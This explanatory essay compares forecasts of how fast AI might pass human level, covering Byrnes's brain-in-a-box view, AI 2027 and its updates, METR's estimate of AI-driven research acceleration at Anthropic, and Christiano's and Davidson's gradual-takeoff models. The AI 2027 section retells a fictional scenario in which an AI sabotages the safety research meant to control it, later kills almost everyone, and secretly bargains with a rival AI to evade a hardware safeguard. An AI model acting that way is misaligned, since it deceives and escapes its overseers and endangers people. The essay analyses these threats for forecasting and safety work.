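Chess computers before AlphaZero, by contrast, took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than the best humans. Their strength is usually measured in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead scores about ten out of eleven. A beginner is rated around 800. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program at this level to 1957 or earlier. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not prove that it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts puts the point when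 programs passed the best humans in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the highest human rating was 2851.

Other games took decades too. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 but did not pass the best players until 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), about the computer game, covers only the range from beginner to high professional level. AI Impacts also studied draughts and ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories.

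| Task | Part of the human range | Time AI took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best human | More than 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to better than the best human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained human to trained human | 3 years |

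These results surprised people who had expected AI to pass through the human range quickly. On a scale of intelligence from a mouse to Einstein, the distance between an ordinary person and Einstein looks tiny, so an AI that improved steadily from a mouse's level should pass both at nearly the same time. The blogger Scott Alexander had found this argument very convincing, but in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* he wrote that Grace's evidence was against it.

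However, the four hours are how long one finished program, AlphaZero, took to train, while the 49 years are how long researchers took to invent better programs and get faster computers. Chess players also differ in skill largely because some have practised for twenty years and others have just learned the rules, and a program that learns by itself can catch up on practice very quickly.

Byrnes's scenario requires both times to be short. The best comparison for his research time is probably AlphaGo, the program that brought deep learning to top-level Go. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 19 months later in May 2017, which is within Byrnes's two years. But AlphaGo first learned from human games, so it was not the kind of program he has in mind. AlphaGo and AlphaZero also belonged to one of the richest companies in the world, and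 AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its practice games.

### Which pattern would a general system follow?

A general system would cross the human range quickly, as AlphaZero did, if a single method could learn every kind of skill and its makers had nearly finished developing that method before it did anything impressive. If every stage needed a new idea or much more hardware, the system would improve slowly, like the older chess programs. Byrnes expects the fast crossing because the human brain shows that one method can cover many fields.

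Greenblatt thinks that even AlphaZero's example is less dramatic than it looks. He measures skill in standard deviations, a measure of the usual spread in skill among players. He puts a skilled human at 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program at about 7.5. He estimates that AlphaZero gained between 2 and 4 standard deviations from each tenfold increase in computation, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take about 30 to 300 times as much computation.

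For general AI around the level of top human experts, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase in computation, so the same climb of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much. A small team would be very unlikely to manage that, if it is possible at all. He also considers a faster case, in which the gain rises to between 4 and 6 standard deviations at the human level. AI could then cross the human range in months or perhaps weeks. He has some reason to take this case seriously, since he guesses that a human brain ten times larger would gain about 4 standard deviations in IQ once its other problems were solved.

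Go is also unusually easy to practise. Every game ends with a clear result, and losing does no harm. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A company's strategy or a new drug may take years to test, and a failure can be expensive. A brain-like system would presumably need fewer attempts than AlphaGo Zero, as people do, but it would still have to wait for some of the results. It might therefore master mathematics and programming in weeks but take much longer over medicine or business.

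Each pattern could therefore be right for some skills. That would still be alarming if the skills that came first were enough to take control. Otherwise, it would be much less like Byrnes's scenario.

### Would someone have found it already?

Christiano has long argued that very profitable technologies seldom appear out of nowhere, so if a far better kind of AI were possible, companies would probably have found at least a crude form of it. Byrnes agrees that such surprises are rare but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also cites the study of cause and effect in statistics, which he says confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

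Suitcase wheels show that people can overlook an easy idea, but no industry was spending billions of dollars a year looking for them. The chain reaction is a better comparison, since it was very powerful and depended on physics that nobody had known a few years earlier. For Byrnes, though, the human cortex matters more than any of these cases because it proves that a better way of learning exists, however technology has usually developed. The last stage of finding it could still be long.

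Language models might also become superintelligent first. Byrnes doesn't believe they will, however much extra training or surrounding software they get, but he says he could be wrong and wants others to prepare for it. Greenblatt gives a 65% chance that language models will be the main route to AI that fully automates AI research, assuming that human-level AI arrives before 2035. He gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligence will come mainly from scaling up language models. So he thinks a new method could well lead to superintelligence, but expects earlier AI to change the world before that method takes over.

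That earlier AI might discover the new method. Byrnes doubts it, because he expects language models to remain helpful tools, like search engines and programming software. He adds that who finds the method matters little to him, since he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But it would matter to the scenario, because a world in which AI could make such a discovery would already have changed a great deal, and the companies that owned the AI would be much better placed than a small team to use the result.

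### What could slow it down?

Christiano argues that if AI can gain a lot from running faster and in many copies, developers will use these advantages before AI reaches the human level, to make up for whatever it still does badly, rather than save them all for a sudden jump afterwards. Byrnes replies that something would then have to slow progress enough to keep the new AI from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, without stopping it from doing impressive things, and he cannot think of anything that would. He adds that if researchers did get stuck, they could look for tricks in some 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

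Greenblatt's candidate is efficiency. The first brain-like system might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, while already being better than them at some tasks. It would take time to make it learn as efficiently as a brain. A large company could run the inefficient version in its data centres long before anyone could run the efficient one on a gaming card. Greenblatt expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before superintelligence fits on such a card.

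Another commenter suggested that the brain may combine something like twenty separate innovations, and that an AI with half of them should already be useful, because evolution works in small steps and each step usually has to be useful by itself. Byrnes answered that an AI missing any essential part wouldn't be able to do anything beyond what language models can already do. He thinks people will start to notice the new method only when it is almost complete.

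A third commenter defended him with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it from simpler machines that worked, but somebody who copied a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place. This is a good answer to the argument from evolution if researchers are copying the brain. If they are inventing something new with only a few hints from neuroscience, they are more likely to get a series of poor but working versions first.

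The new method could also start as an addition to language models. Greenblatt thinks developers would train a brain-like system on large amounts of human text because that would make it useful sooner, which would also give the world more warning. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because a system that learns by imitation starts repeating a baffling remark instead of asking what it means, as a clever person would. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from imitation, and that what matters is whether developers can find some use for human data. They have a strong commercial reason to try, and it would be surprising if all that text were worthless to a system that could learn from anything.

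Greenblatt thinks the money already going into AI is some evidence against Byrnes's view. Gradual accounts of takeoff predicted huge investment before superintelligence, while the brain-in-a-box account predicted little about it. He counts this as about two-to-one evidence for a slower takeoff. That would lower 50% confidence in the sudden version to 33%, but 90% confidence only to 82%.

Greenblatt puts the probability of the basement version at about 3%. In this version, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes's forecast is broader and would also fit a takeoff that lasted eighteen months. Greenblatt gives about 10% to a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and thinks people in AI safety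 tend to underrate this possibility.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes argued in 2025 that a simple method could stay hidden for a long time. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. He wrote that companies might or might not have found a proof if they had spent billions of dollars on it. He also thought the proof might look elegant once found.

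On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it. Alpöge published the proof, which is 17 million lines long and written in the proof language Lean (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

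The proof removes an example from Byrnes's argument but does not refute it. Able people failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years before a proof was found, and he expects the secret of the cortex to be found in the same way. But the proof came after companies had spent billions of dollars on AI, so the hypothesis is no longer an example of a problem that effort and money cannot solve. If AI can help find ideas that people have missed for that long, it might also help find Byrnes's learning method, and his scenario could begin sooner than he thought.

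The proof is also not elegant so far. It would fill about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge first said 250,000, which he later called a joke. He suspects that most of the proof is unnecessary, so a short version may still be found.

The proof's implications for Byrnes's view of language models are less clear. He never predicted that they would fail at this problem. In mid-2026, he wrote that they do best where they have both human ideas to imitate and a way to check answers automatically. Mathematics has both. He thinks they will always lack a certain human ability to figure things out, especially over long periods, but he admitted that he found it hard to turn this into definite predictions. That makes his view difficult to refute with any single achievement.

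People also did much of the work. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the AI for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. This fits Byrnes's view that language models need a person to keep a large project on course. It doesn't show that Claude couldn't have succeeded alone, because nobody tested that.

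The proof does count against one of his claims. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which is something search engines and programming software don't provide. Language models have become more like research colleagues than Byrnes expected in 2025, though they don't yet work independently.

Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero implies a harder test. Mathematicians took about 200 years to get from early number theory to the Langlands programme, a large set of links between different parts of mathematics. AlphaGo Zero went past centuries of human knowledge about Go in a few days. Byrnes wrote in mid-2026 that language models had done nothing comparable in mathematics and had only added to what people had built. Mathematicians will have to make sense of the new proof before they can tell whether it contains the beginnings of a theory of its own or only a very long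 combination of known ideas.

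## AI 2027 and its November 2026 update: reaching the threshold by automating research

A large company could also reach the threshold first by using the kind of AI it already sells to do AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells this version as a detailed story with dates. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. His group, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its dates several times. In November 2026 it forecast that AI would probably overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027.

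Eli Lifland, another co-author, retells the plot in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains AI that is especially good at programming. By early 2026, this makes the company's software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. A year later the AI can do nearly all the coding, and China steals the leading model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The AI keeps improving itself and goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

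Staff then notice signs that the AI is sabotaging the research meant to keep it under control, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the authors thought more likely, they carry on. The AI builds up a robot industry in 2028 and kills almost everyone in 2030, once it is sure it can survive without humans. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe, although Lifland says this took luck.

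The takeoff is nearly as sudden as in the brain-in-a-box scenario, and the AI is misaligned. But the company is famous, the government is closely involved, and a rival is only months behind.

### Four milestones

The AI Futures Project describes the route to superintelligence with four milestones, which it expects in this order.

| Milestone | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
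| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without any AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task |

The tests for the coder and the researcher depend on what an employer would choose, so they take some account of cost as well as ability. They are much like Cotra's "parity", the point at which losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people.

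Neither test requires any ability outside the company's own work. Skill at AI research matters most in this version, because better research brings every other skill sooner. AI can therefore start speeding up research long before any system can do everything a human can, and in the story it does so before reaching even the first milestone.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is human-level AI measured against the best expert in each field. Because AI's abilities are uneven, it could arrive well after the Superhuman AI Researcher. The gap might still be short, since by then a company could have thousands of excellent automated researchers working on whatever its AI still did badly.

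### How the AI Futures Model works

The group's forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, is an attempt to quantify this feedback. Its main quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI system with the efficiency of the software. A better training method can raise effective compute as much as a larger data centre can.

The model starts with trends in computing power and in the number of human researchers. It then adds the work done by AI, which at first is mostly help with coding but later includes research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. Faster research improves the software, which raises effective compute, and the next AI system can then do a larger share of the research. In terms of Bostrom's formula, the model estimates how quickly the effort going into AI will grow as AI supplies more of it.

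Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also gave a much simpler calculation for the Automated Coder. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times as fast engineers work with AI's help. Kokotajlo's estimates in August were:

- Engineers at AI companies worked twice as fast with AI, an uplift of 2.
- The extra part, uplift minus 1, doubled every five months.
- AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone at an uplift of 20.

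The extra part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The starting figure is very uncertain. In surveys, Anthropic's employees reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them. An earlier study by METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would take nearly nine doublings and move the date to 2030, a delay of only about two years even with a very sceptical starting figure. This assumes that the doubling continues, which is a big assumption when there is less than a year of data on the trend.

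Several things slow progress in the full model. In August the AI Futures Project added the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The group also expected training compute and the human workforce to grow more slowly. Lifland thought a shortage of good training data would probably cause some delay. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, worried about steps that have to happen one after another, so in a quarter of the simulated futures he made the transition from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI take at least six months.

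The model also leaves out AI that designs and manufactures better chips, which could speed up a takeoff. Lifland and Halstead both adjusted their forecasts for this by hand.

### How the forecasts moved

The title *AI 2027* made the original forecast look more definite than it was. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates they considered equally likely to be too early or too late, were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. Other team members' medians were later in the decade or in the early 2030s.

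| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The later dates of December 2025 came with the first version of the AI Futures Model. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project explained that it had moved the dates earlier again mainly because AI was completing longer programming tasks sooner than expected.

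The group also checked the story against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came largely from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. On the group's own figures, the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the story had predicted by then. The objection was serious because the whole story depends on that speed-up. A reply from the group's side noted that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction, but revenue is a much less direct measure of whether AI is improving AI.

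In August the forecasters still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the much harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, during 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down by much. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

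### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, whether AI was the cause. Between August and October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, along with data on training and staffing. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not try the unreleased models itself.

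METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, roughly 1.9 times as fast.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) could still see a case, from public models alone, for a single jump in early 2026 with no lasting change of pace. That explanation no longer fitted once newer, unreleased internal models were included.

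The estimate is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate was only 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before October 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

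Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

It is harder to say how much of this acceleration was due to AI, because progress can speed up for other reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation at Anthropic. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share.

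Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a real method of doubling the pace of research would probably not be safe to publish. But readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement about the most important point, the share due to AI.

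METR's position gives some reason to trust that judgement. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, and it could publish its main conclusions. It also went further than Anthropic had in public. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated from a private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

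### A year at 1.7 times the pace

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI's share is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. AI's contribution alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

Suppose a company's models would gain 15 points a year on the index without AI's help. At 1.7 times that pace, they gain 25.5 points in a year, which would otherwise have taken 20.4 months. The company ends the year 8.4 months ahead of where it would have been. That is a large lead for a business, but it is far from Yudkowsky's "FOOM", and there would be no intelligence explosion if the multiplier stayed at 1.7.

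Future progress depends heavily on whether the figure keeps rising. If it doubled smoothly over the year, from 1.7 to 3.4, the company would make about 29 months of progress in that time. Another doubling the following year would bring almost five years of progress.

A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress also requires a much larger speed-up in the researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked this out for a doubling of overall progress, in three steps:

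1. Better software is only one source of progress, and more training compute is the other. If the growth of training compute does not change, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, the speed of software progress varies with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
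3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required increase is higher still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra compares a tenfold increase to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to her estimate. But they voted with emoji in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

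Her third step also includes Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find. AI's help therefore has to keep growing just to keep progress at twice its old speed. If AI stopped improving as a researcher, progress would gradually slow towards that old speed.

### What the forecast of 2027 depends on

Lifland and colleagues dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
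|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple growth model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
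| Use only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the methods use data from one company, so the closeness of the dates is weaker support than it seems. If METR had overestimated AI's share, several of the dates would move at once. The February date becomes later if the model also has to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May.

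The last method also calls for caution because, in August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. This surprise is a good reason to expect faster progress, but it is also a reason to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues looked for what the model had got wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

#### Computing power for experiments

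The main objection to METR's 80% is that it doesn't account for the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth only in the computing power used for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly work much faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

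Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt:

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by ten and research compute stays the same, software progresses about 3.5 times as fast. If the company also multiplies its research compute by ten, software progresses ten times as fast. Someone who saw only the increases in labour and progress would credit AI with gains that came from the extra compute.

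Copying AI researchers does not add computers for their experiments. If research compute is as important as the equation suggests, chip factories and power stations could partly set the pace of automated research. Even so, in the same equation, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would make software progress about 45 times as fast, unless some experiments could not be made smaller or fewer.

*AI 2027* had an answer to an earlier form of this objection. According to a passage from Astral Codex Ten reproduced on the fan wiki page *ai 2027*, roughly half of AI's progress since 2020 came from better algorithms. If algorithms improved ten times as fast while computing power stayed constant, overall progress would be about five times as fast. But the tenfold speedup is an assumption, and researchers might not be able to achieve it without many more experiments. The stronger part of the reply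 is that clever researchers waste fewer experiments, though nobody yet knows how much this can reduce the number they need.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version.

#### Results that a program can check

Most tasks in the index have answers that a program can check. AI does best on such tasks, so a trend in the index may exaggerate progress on the rest of a researcher's job. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check, AI could complete jobs around 20 times as long as on METR's usual set of tasks. The author had expected them to be only about four times as long. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, AI could complete only jobs a third to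 half as long as on METR's set.

Much AI research is easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a new training method raises a model's scores, but the choice of what to research is much harder to judge. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts in research taste, but those results came from tasks with checkable answers. An AI could therefore become excellent at running experiments but remain mediocre at choosing which ones to run, in which case the people making those choices would limit the pace of research.

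There is fairly strong evidence of some acceleration at Anthropic, but the evidence for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is weaker, because that outcome also depends on AI's help continuing to grow quickly and on experiments and human decisions not slowing progress. The forecast is reasonable, but a delay of several years would not be surprising.

### One leader or two

In Lifland's account, the United States and China each have a superintelligence, and no single system ends up in control. In the more likely ending, both systems are misaligned. The two governments agree to run AI only on new chips that are supposed to guarantee its good behaviour. But the two AIs have made a bargain, and the system on the new chips pursues the goals of both. The happier ending has a similar deal, but the American AI is aligned with the people who built it.

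In the scenario, China can keep up because it steals the model's weights. In November, Lifland and colleagues again warned of theft, this time in the real world. They thought that if an American company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and might also get the weights.

Automated research could widen a lead considerably if only one company had it. In August the group estimated that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones. If the leader now progressed at 1.7 times the old pace for a year and its rival did not speed up, the lead would grow by another 8.4 months. The rival would then need more than 15 months at the old pace to reach the leader's level.

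If the rival's own AI gives it the same speed-up, the leader's lead time shrinks instead. The rival is still just as far behind in progress, but it now makes seven months' worth of progress in about four. The leader would need to reach a decisive strategic advantage within those four months, or keep accelerating faster than its rival.

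## Gradual arrival and many systems: the alternatives of Christiano and Drexler

*AI 2027* moves the scenario from a basement to a famous company, but its AI still goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Two researchers reject more basic parts of the scenario. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, denies that human-level AI would arrive suddenly. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, denied that anyone would need a single system that could do everything. A reader can accept either objection without accepting the other.

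### Slightly worse versions first

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of human-level AI would have almost as much impact. Weaker systems would therefore come first, and they would have transformed the world before any one system could do everything a human can. He thought this kind of reasoning had a great record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

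People who expect a fast takeoff usually argue that something would make the last step special. Christiano briefly answered several of these arguments.

| Reason to expect a jump | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI will improve itself | Weaker AI will improve itself too, only more slowly |
| Companies will be able to deploy it much faster than earlier AI | Slightly weaker AI will take only slightly longer to deploy |
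| Scaling up a trained model will produce a leap | Somebody will have trained a weaker model before that |
| AI will improve radically once it crosses a threshold of generality | It will cross that threshold long before it can transform the world |
| Everything depends on one secret ingredient | There is no obvious reason to think so |

These answers make it likely that a weaker system would come first, but they don't establish how much earlier. Most of them are consistent with a gap of two weeks, which would be too short for anyone to prepare.

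Christiano thought the best argument against him was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If an AI slightly worse than humans were like a chimpanzee, it would be almost useless, and the next version could change everything. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought such an AI would almost certainly be powerful enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it were introduced into the world of 2018, but he expected that it would actually have to compete with systems nearly as good.

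Byrnes rejects the claim about impact because he expects his new kind of AI to be less useful than language models until it is almost complete. Language models have followed Christiano's pattern, since people found each generation useful before a better one replaced it.

### Why "slow" is still fast

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times an ordinary rate of 3%. For example, annual output could rise from $100 trillion to $200 trillion over four years, then reach $400 trillion a year later. Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, so Christiano's slow takeoff is closer to what Bostrom called moderate.

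The economy has nearly always followed the slow pattern, even during the Industrial Revolution. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. This seems to have happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, at some point in the six thousand years before that. Estimates for those early periods are rough.

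Christiano had described the opposing view as a belief that economic growth would leap from 3% to 3000% without passing through 30%. Yudkowsky objected to this description in 2021. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year, with no economic boom, until AI suddenly killed everyone.

Economic output can also be a misleading measure of AI progress. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy with one part driven by AI and another driven by everything else. AI may improve steadily for years while its part is too small to affect the total much. If the AI part starts at a thousandth of the rest and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%, total output grows by about 4% in the first year and 80% in the third.

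| Year | AI part | Everything else | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 103 | 104 |
| 2 | 10 | 106 | 116 |
| 3 | 100 | 109 | 209 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 113 | 1,113 |

The AI part never jumps, but total output rises by only 16% in the first two years, then by 80% in the third and more than fivefold in the fourth. Christiano's test would classify this as a fast takeoff, so someone who believes in gradual AI progress can still expect a fast takeoff by that test.

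In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) prefers to measure progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields will make in each calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI now expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

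### How often technology jumps

Christiano's claim about the history of technology is partly testable. AI Impacts searched for inventions and events that pushed some measure of progress far above its earlier trend, and measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. It called jumps of at least ten years substantial and jumps of at least a hundred years large.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covered 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. In all, 63 separate events produced 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. But a trend can be so irregular that an apparent jump means little. Grace (2020) reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* that only ten events clearly brought more progress on some measure than another century of the old trend would have.

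AI Impacts chose cases where sudden progress might have occurred, so the share of technologies that jumped in its sample, half, should be far higher than the share among technologies in general. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the ordinary rate of large jumps extremely low. None of the arguments that AI would be different convinced AI Impacts, though it considered the question open.

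The study supports Christiano's view that a sudden jump needs a special explanation. It provides less evidence about how long a takeoff would last, because a trend without jumps can still be steep.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson estimated how long a takeoff without jumps would last. He measured from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" meant that organisations could profitably put the AI to work within a year, and that there was enough computing power to replace everyone doing those tasks.

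Davidson's best guess was that AI at the end would need 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI at the start, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. He then estimated how quickly developers could achieve that increase.

| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows about threefold a year, with no help from AI | 8 years |
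| The same, with a more careful model of human investment | 12 years |
| AI also speeds up research and economic growth | 5 years |
| Median of many simulations with varied assumptions | 3 years |

A tenth of the simulations took less than ten months, and a tenth took more than twelve years. Davidson also thought that AI would then probably take less than a year to go from matching human professionals at all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them.

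The distance from partial to full automation might be short, partly because automating a fifth of a job is awkward. The tasks in an office depend on each other, and a company can take decades to reorganise itself around a new machine. AI that replaces the whole worker might arrive before the company has reorganised around AI that replaces part of one. But machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people worked in farming, without having brought anyone close to automating the rest. AI could likewise do a large share of today's work by methods that fall well short of doing all of it.

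If companies used the AI at Davidson's starting point wherever it was profitable, it could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion, which would be hard to miss. But Davidson gave roughly a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year when it first became able to disempower humanity. In that case, the economy would still look fairly ordinary when AI became dangerous, even though progress in AI had been continuous.

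The model assumes that larger and better versions of existing methods can reach human level, and that abilities improve smoothly as research continues. It therefore cannot test Byrnes's prediction of a new method, and it does not show that jumps in ability won't happen. It is useful because it shows that a takeoff without jumps could still take only a few years, or even less than one.

### Drexler's services

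Davidson's definition of the endpoint covers either one AI that can do everything or many narrow AIs that can collectively do everything. He thought his model suited the second interpretation better.

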